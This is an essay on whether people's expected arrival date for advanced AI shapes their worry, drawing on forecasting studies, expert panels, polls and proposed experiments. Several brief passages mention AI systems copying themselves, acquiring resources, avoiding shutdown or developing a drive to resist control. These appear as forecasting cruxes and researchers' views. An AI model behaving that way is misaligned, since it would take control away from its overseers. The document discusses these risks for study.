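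Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the claim with predictions going back to the 1950s. For 55 of them, they could estimate when the predictor would die and compare that with the predicted date. Only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is close to chance, since an even spread from 30 years before death to 30 years after it would put about 17% in that range.

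The predictors' ages provide another test. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would predict it in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so age and the predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the actual correlation as −0.017, practically zero.

This result also counts against the idea that the opposite wish influences predictions. People who fear advanced AI might want it to arrive just after they die, in which case a 30-year-old would predict a much later date than a 70-year-old. However, people who avoid a subject because it frightens them are unlikely to publish predictions about it. Many of these predictions were also made when few people had heard that AI might be dangerous, so a wish to avoid that danger could hardly have influenced them.

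The idea that forecasters favour a date about twenty years away has more support. Of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could reduce to a single date, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The count of 34 doesn't depend on who is classed as an expert.

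Career interests could produce a cluster of forecasts around twenty years, but so could ignorance. "Twenty years" is a natural answer from someone who thinks something is possible but has no idea how to do it. The median Metaculus forecast for AI has also moved much closer since 2020, which would be strange if forecasters mainly wanted to choose dates too distant to test.

Recent forecasting errors aren't clear evidence of wishful thinking either. Some of the public may have underestimated AI progress because they wanted it to be slow. But superforecasters also did badly in Todd's comparison, and their reputations depend on being right. A general habit of expecting the future to resemble the past would explain both groups' mistakes.

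The public's answers look wishful in some surveys but not in others. Far more of the Swedes surveyed by Fors Connolly and colleagues expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs than expected it to harm employment or democracy. Wishful thinking could explain this, but so could good reasons to think breakthroughs more likely. Many Americans, however, expect superhuman AI within five years, a belief that is unlikely to comfort them unless they are looking forward to it.

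### A charge that both sides make

People who worry about AI can also have reasons to prefer an early forecast. Ann gave up her job because she expects advanced AI in five years. If it takes fifty, she gave it up decades too early, and she may find that harder to accept than Ben would find an early date. A charity that works on AI safety can probably raise money more easily for an emergency than for a problem its donors' grandchildren will face.

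An AI company that is raising money benefits if investors think advanced AI is close, as 80,000 Hours warned when it discussed company leaders' forecasts, but it may also benefit if regulators think the dangers are remote. An observer could therefore accuse the company of bias whether it gave an early date or a late one.

In a version of their study revised in September 2026, Truong and colleagues list arguments about existential risk made by guests on Fridman's podcast. Six speakers blamed complacency or denial for delays to safety work, in some cases arguing that researchers avoid the subject because the risks are unsettling. On the other side, one speaker attributed talk of existential risk to the status anxiety of prominent men used to being the cleverest person in the room, and another compared it to a new religion.

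Only two speakers argued that a distant date makes the risk less urgent, and they gave practical reasons like Ng's and Hanson's. That is surprisingly few, given how many experts in Field's survey thought AGI too distant to worry about. Guests who talk for hours about AI may need a more interesting argument than that AGI is far away, or they may tend not to believe that it is.

Most of the disagreement on the podcast was about how AI works and what it will do. In the original analysis, Truong and colleagues compared 1,072 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk and looked for where each pair first diverged. The pairs first diverged on a claim about cause and effect in 37% of cases, on a forecast in 27%, and on a moral claim in only 1%, although speakers left most of their moral assumptions unstated and the language models had to infer them.

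The speakers talk about causes and forecasts, but their reasoning may still be motivated. Kunda argues that people who want to reach a conclusion look for respectable reasons to support it, so motivated speakers would talk this way just as sincere inquirers would. Truong and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers believe what they do.

### Changing the wish and nothing else

An experiment could test for motivated reasoning about AI by giving everyone the same evidence and changing only what they would like to be true. For example, participants could all read the same summary of recent AI progress. Half would then learn that if advanced AI is close, the government plans to pay for safety research out of its existing budget. The other half would learn that it plans to restrict the AI tools they use at work. If the second group predicted later dates for advanced AI, the likely reason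 would be that they disliked the plan. The same government department should propose both plans, so that neither group has more reason to distrust the summary.

Researchers could also randomly give some participants shares in an AI company and others shares in a business that advanced AI would ruin, then ask both groups when they expect advanced AI to arrive. Receiving the shares would give participants no information about AI, so a difference between the groups' predicted dates would be hard to explain without wishful thinking.

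The studies that Kunda reviewed suggest a further check. People relied less on first impressions if they learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements to others, but not if they learned this afterwards. If an early warning also narrowed the gap between the two groups of shareholders, it would suggest that their stakes had affected how they read the evidence, and not just what they chose to say.

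Such experiments would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The largest experiment that Duke Today describes had 188 people in total.

The main experiments on attitudes to AI varied the forecast date or the headlines that people read, but not the cost of a remedy or what participants stood to gain. Menon and Zhang found that people's expectations were hard to change, which could mean that people were protecting a comfortable belief or that they found the forecasts unconvincing. The argument that people expect advanced AI to arrive late because that belief is comfortable therefore rests mostly on its plausibility and on mixed results from research on other topics.

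Even good evidence of bias would not show that a forecast was wrong. Bias matters more when listeners can't check a claim and have only the speaker's word for it. It is therefore reasonable to give less weight to a chief executive's forecast when it comes without reasons. If the executive does give reasons, listeners can check them, and should do so even if the executive has an interest in being believed.

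Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued on Fridman's podcast that advanced AI will arrive gradually and that people will make it safe along the way, as engineers did with jet engines over decades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warning that superintelligent AI can't be controlled, argued on the same podcast that a single failure could be fatal for humanity. Each had a possible motive for his view, since LeCun worked for a company that develops AI and Yampolskiy has built much of his reputation on the danger. But those motives are not evidence about whether people would survive the first serious failure and be able to learn from it, as they did after plane crashes.

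## Expert disagreement and shifting opinion as tests of the explanations

Practical reasons, discounting, abstractness and wishful thinking could each leave Ben equally calm, so we can't tell from his calm alone which is responsible. But the four explanations predict different responses when one circumstance changes and the rest stay the same.

| Explanation | Later date | Later date, same probability | Older respondent | More vivid description | Costlier remedy |
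|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical reasons | Probability and priority fall | Only priority falls | No change | No change | No change in beliefs |
| Pure time preference | Priority falls | Priority falls just as much | No change | No change | No change in beliefs |
| Not living to see it | Worry and priority fall | Worry and priority fall | Both fall faster with the date | No change | No change in beliefs |
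| Abstractness | Worry falls | Worry falls | No clear prediction | Worry rises, mostly for late dates | No change in beliefs |
| Motivated reasoning | People accept a late date and resist an early one | The same | No clear prediction | Worry rises, or people reject the description | People predict later dates or lower probabilities |

The last column covers beliefs rather than policy support because anyone has reason to support a policy less when it costs more. A policy's cost isn't evidence of when advanced AI will arrive, so it shouldn't affect a person's forecast.

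No study has tested all these predictions for AI. Arguments among forecasters and polls repeated since 2023 test a few of them.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side changed the other's mind much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

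The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. For eight weeks the participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

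The median forecast of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three had a practical reason to worry less, since they now expected people to make better use of the remaining time.

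The groups disagreed much less when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
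| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is a median, and medians don't have to add up.)

For these outcomes, the groups were 27 percentage points apart for the period before 2100 but only 10 points apart over 1,000 years, so a little over 60% of the gap was about when and not whether. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) therefore stressed that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next millennium.

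However, timing explains much less of the original dispute about existential catastrophe. The concerned group's forecast of such a catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including milder outcomes reduced the ratio to about five, a much larger drop than the further fall to 1.3 when the deadline was extended to 3023. The thousand-year figures also combine extinction with milder harms, so they can't show whether the sceptics expect extinction to come late or never.

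Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that only people could do, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. They put the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely at 20%, compared with the concerned group's 4%. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be very different "if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

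Two people can agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree by centuries about when it will become dangerous. A survey that covers only arrival dates will miss this difference.

Forecasts for the near future didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

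Participants also disagreed about whether fast progress would be bad news. The median concerned participant saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic saw a 2% chance. But when asked what such growth would imply about existential catastrophe, ten of the 22 said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower and four said it would be the same. Some thought that an AI useful enough to cause such growth would have to be fairly controllable. Persuading participants that AI will transform the economy early would therefore have made some of them less worried.

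Some sceptics thought the risk was important even though they gave it a low probability. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should produce the same policy response as a 25% chance.

The project can't show whether anyone discounted the future, because participants mainly gave probabilities. Someone who didn't care about the people of 2090 could give the same forecast as someone who did. The 22 participants were also an unusual group. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project. The results do count against the idea that sceptics are calm only because they haven't thought about the subject, since 80 hours of thinking about it hardly changed the median forecast.

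### The institute's expert panel

The institute has since surveyed a larger panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts accounted for only about half the variation in their forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Sorting experts by a single forecast date would therefore hide much of that uncertainty, because many who give late dates also take early ones seriously.

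The panel expected much slower progress than the AI company leaders who warned that superintelligence was imminent, but some of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Todd, AI solved one in September 2026.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, under different assumptions about progress. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers. The results come closest to showing how much a later date lowers the probability that experts give.

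| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some of the fivefold difference by 2100 comes from how long people would be exposed to advanced AI. If the slow scenario led to the same AI in 2065 instead of 2030, people would live with it for 35 years of this century instead of 70. At a constant yearly risk, that would account for about a factor of two. The lost time to adapt and any other differences between the scenarios would account for the remaining factor of about two and a half.

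Even in the rapid scenario, about half the risk falls after 2050, at least two decades after AI has overtaken people, so a disaster could come much later than advanced AI itself.

The panel also includes members of the public, who expect slower progress than the experts do. If expecting advanced AI sooner made people more pessimistic about it, the public should be the most optimistic group. The table combines that survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from a few weeks earlier.

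| | AI reliably completes eight-hour software tasks | Chance of a major AI harm by 2050 | Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 62% | 58% |
| Public | 2037 | 35% | 42% |

The superforecasters expected the fastest progress and gave the highest chance of a "major harm", an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage, but they were also the most optimistic overall. The public expected the slowest progress and was the least optimistic. The three groups also differ in education, income and familiarity with AI, so comparing them can't show what causes what, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm while fearing a catastrophe. But the comparison does show how easily other differences between people can outweigh any effect of when they expect advanced AI.

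### What divides AI researchers

Field's survey offers another explanation for why experts disagree. He found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one see future AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. Experts in the other see it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and resist control.

Experts who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were somewhat more likely to hold the tool view. They were also more likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks (a correlation of 0.33), that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (0.30), and that existing machine-learning methods can't produce AGI. These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.33 means that the two beliefs share only about 11% of their variation.

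Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. For example, 63% of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew this idea better were less likely to hold the tool view. But they were not significantly less likely to say that AGI is too far away, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain that belief. That belief was more common among people who knew a difficult machine learning concept, perhaps because people who build AI systems see more of their failures.

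Field asked experts when AGI should be built, but apparently not when they expected it to exist. So an expert who called it "too far away" might have meant 2045 or 2200.

Field also randomly assigned the experts one of four short readings. One was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. If the abstractness explanation is right, the vivid account should have increased concern. None of the readings changed opinions significantly, and one respondent dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed anything short of a large effect.

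Truong and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration, like the podcast debates they analysed, focused more on causes and forecasts than on morals. If experts disagreed mainly because some gave less weight to later lives, they should have argued more about what people owe to future generations. Pure time preference therefore seems a poor explanation of why experts disagree, although it could still affect how much each of them does about the danger.

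### Worry since 2023

Polls provide another test. Since 2023, experts have moved their forecasts for advanced AI earlier. If expecting it sooner makes people worry more, and the public's expectations have followed the experts', polls should show that concern has risen.

Concern fell at first. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. In November that year, YouGov found 43% among 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. The drop is too large to be chance, although differences in how the surveys found respondents or what they asked beforehand could explain part of it. Over the same period, forecasters were mostly moving their predicted dates for advanced AI closer.

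Later polls show concern rising among liberals but not conservatives, although both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

A poll that September found a similar partisan divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

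The natural interpretation is that political identity now affects how people respond to news about AI. When a subject becomes political, people can adopt the opinions of leaders and commentators they trust without studying it themselves. Liberals may also trust the government less to control AI since a Republican administration took office in January 2025. That would give them a practical reason for concern, because they would expect the government to make worse use of whatever time remains before advanced AI arrives. Conservatives who dislike regulation may have become more reluctant to acknowledge a problem that seems to require it, as Republicans were in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment.

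Other results make political identity look less important. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decision-making, found in 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. Together, political alignment and other personal characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in concern. But the overall score combined 16 worries, so averaging them could have hidden a political division over extinction. The partisan gap may also extend beyond AI. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

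The trend can't show whether expected dates affect concern unless pollsters also know when each group expects advanced AI. Suppose that in both groups, the share who are concerned rises by one percentage point for each year closer they expect it to be. To explain the trend, liberals' expected dates would have had to move 19 years closer and conservatives' one year further away. Most people's dates couldn't have moved 19 years closer if the AIMS survey was right that the median American in 2023 already expected superintelligence within five years. But if many liberals had expected it after 2050 and then changed their minds, the change in dates could explain much of the rise in their concern.

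The public's expectations probably haven't changed that much. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how much AI would have affected society by 2040, using a scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Superforecasters' average answer rose by 0.39 levels and experts' by 0.20, but the public's by only 0.07. These figures don't separate liberals from conservatives, and they cover less than a year.

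Worry is also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov published the article in a week with several prominent warnings about AI. Such warnings could make people worry more, expect advanced AI sooner, or both, so a rise in worry at that moment is weak evidence that they now expect it sooner.

Pollsters could learn more by repeating an April 2023 survey in which Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how worried they were, how likely they thought extinction was within 10 and within 50 years, and whether AI would become more intelligent than people. If liberals now gave a much higher chance of extinction within 10 years but about the same chance within 50, their worry would have risen as they came to expect the danger sooner. If both estimates had risen equally, they would probably have changed their minds about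 the danger itself.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could test the explanations together if it randomly assigned four features of a description of an AI catastrophe independently of one another.

| Feature | One version | Other version | Question to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2031 | 2061 | When do you expect this, if ever? |
| Probability | 2% | 20% | How likely do you think it is? |
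| Vividness | General terms | One town, day by day | How clearly can you picture it, and do you believe it? |
| Remedy | AI companies pay for safety tests | The government restricts AI tools you use | How much would this cost you? |

The four features produce 16 versions of the text, and each participant would read one. The texts should be about the same length. They should also state that the probability already accounts for any preparations people will make before the date. Otherwise, participants who read about 2061 could reasonably assume that the extra 30 years would make the catastrophe less likely.

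The most important check is whether the texts change the date participants expect, because Menon and Zhang's texts had little effect on how soon people expected job losses. With 3,200 participants, half of them assigned to each date, the experiment could reliably detect a difference in worry of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Suppose again that expecting a catastrophe a year sooner raises worry by 0.01 standard deviations. The two groups' expected dates would then have to differ by at least ten years, on average, for the experiment to reliably detect the effect. A pilot study should find texts that can produce this gap before anyone pays for the full experiment. One option is to give participants the reasoning behind a forecast and let them question it.

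Some people won't believe either date, so the researchers should ask another group of participants to suppose that the date is correct. This avoids the problem, but those participants may report what they think they ought to feel. A result found in both groups would be more convincing than a result found in only one.

Participants should then answer questions on all four kinds of concern, in random order:

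- Felt worry: how anxious the description made them, and a month later how often they had thought about it since.
- Judged probability: the chance, as a percentage, that the catastrophe will really happen.
- Priority: how they would divide $20 of real money between themselves, a charity working on AI safety and a charity working on something else.
- Support for policy: whether they favour the remedy they read about and, separately, one that is the same in every version.

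The priority question should also state that a dollar given now reduces the danger by the same amount at either date. Otherwise, people might give less for 2061 because they expect later donors to do the work better. If they believed the statement and still gave less, that would suggest discounting, abstractness or self-interest. The vivid text should shrink the gap between the dates if abstractness causes it, but make no difference if the cause is pure time preference.

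If self-interest explains why people worry less about a later date, the drop in worry should depend on their age. By the earlier survival calculation, moving the date from 2031 to 2061 should matter little to a selfish 30-year-old and a great deal to a selfish 65-year-old. The researchers can't assign ages, but they can recruit equal numbers of young and old adults and ask whether they have children or grandchildren.

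The remedy's effect on the dates people predict would test for motivated reasoning, as in the simpler experiment with two government plans. Comparing this effect between liberals and conservatives would also help explain the split in YouGov's polls.

Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another requires many more people. Detecting that the vivid text shrinks the gap between the dates by a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 12,800 participants, four times as many as detecting a difference of that size between the dates themselves. Calderon and colleagues' replication had slightly fewer participants, so a study this large would probably require many laboratories to cooperate.

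At the end, each participant should see both dates together and choose which catastrophe to make less likely. If the same people worried equally about 2031 and 2061 when shown one date, but strongly preferred to prevent the earlier catastrophe when shown both, the life-saving surveys and Menon and Zhang's experiment would no longer conflict.
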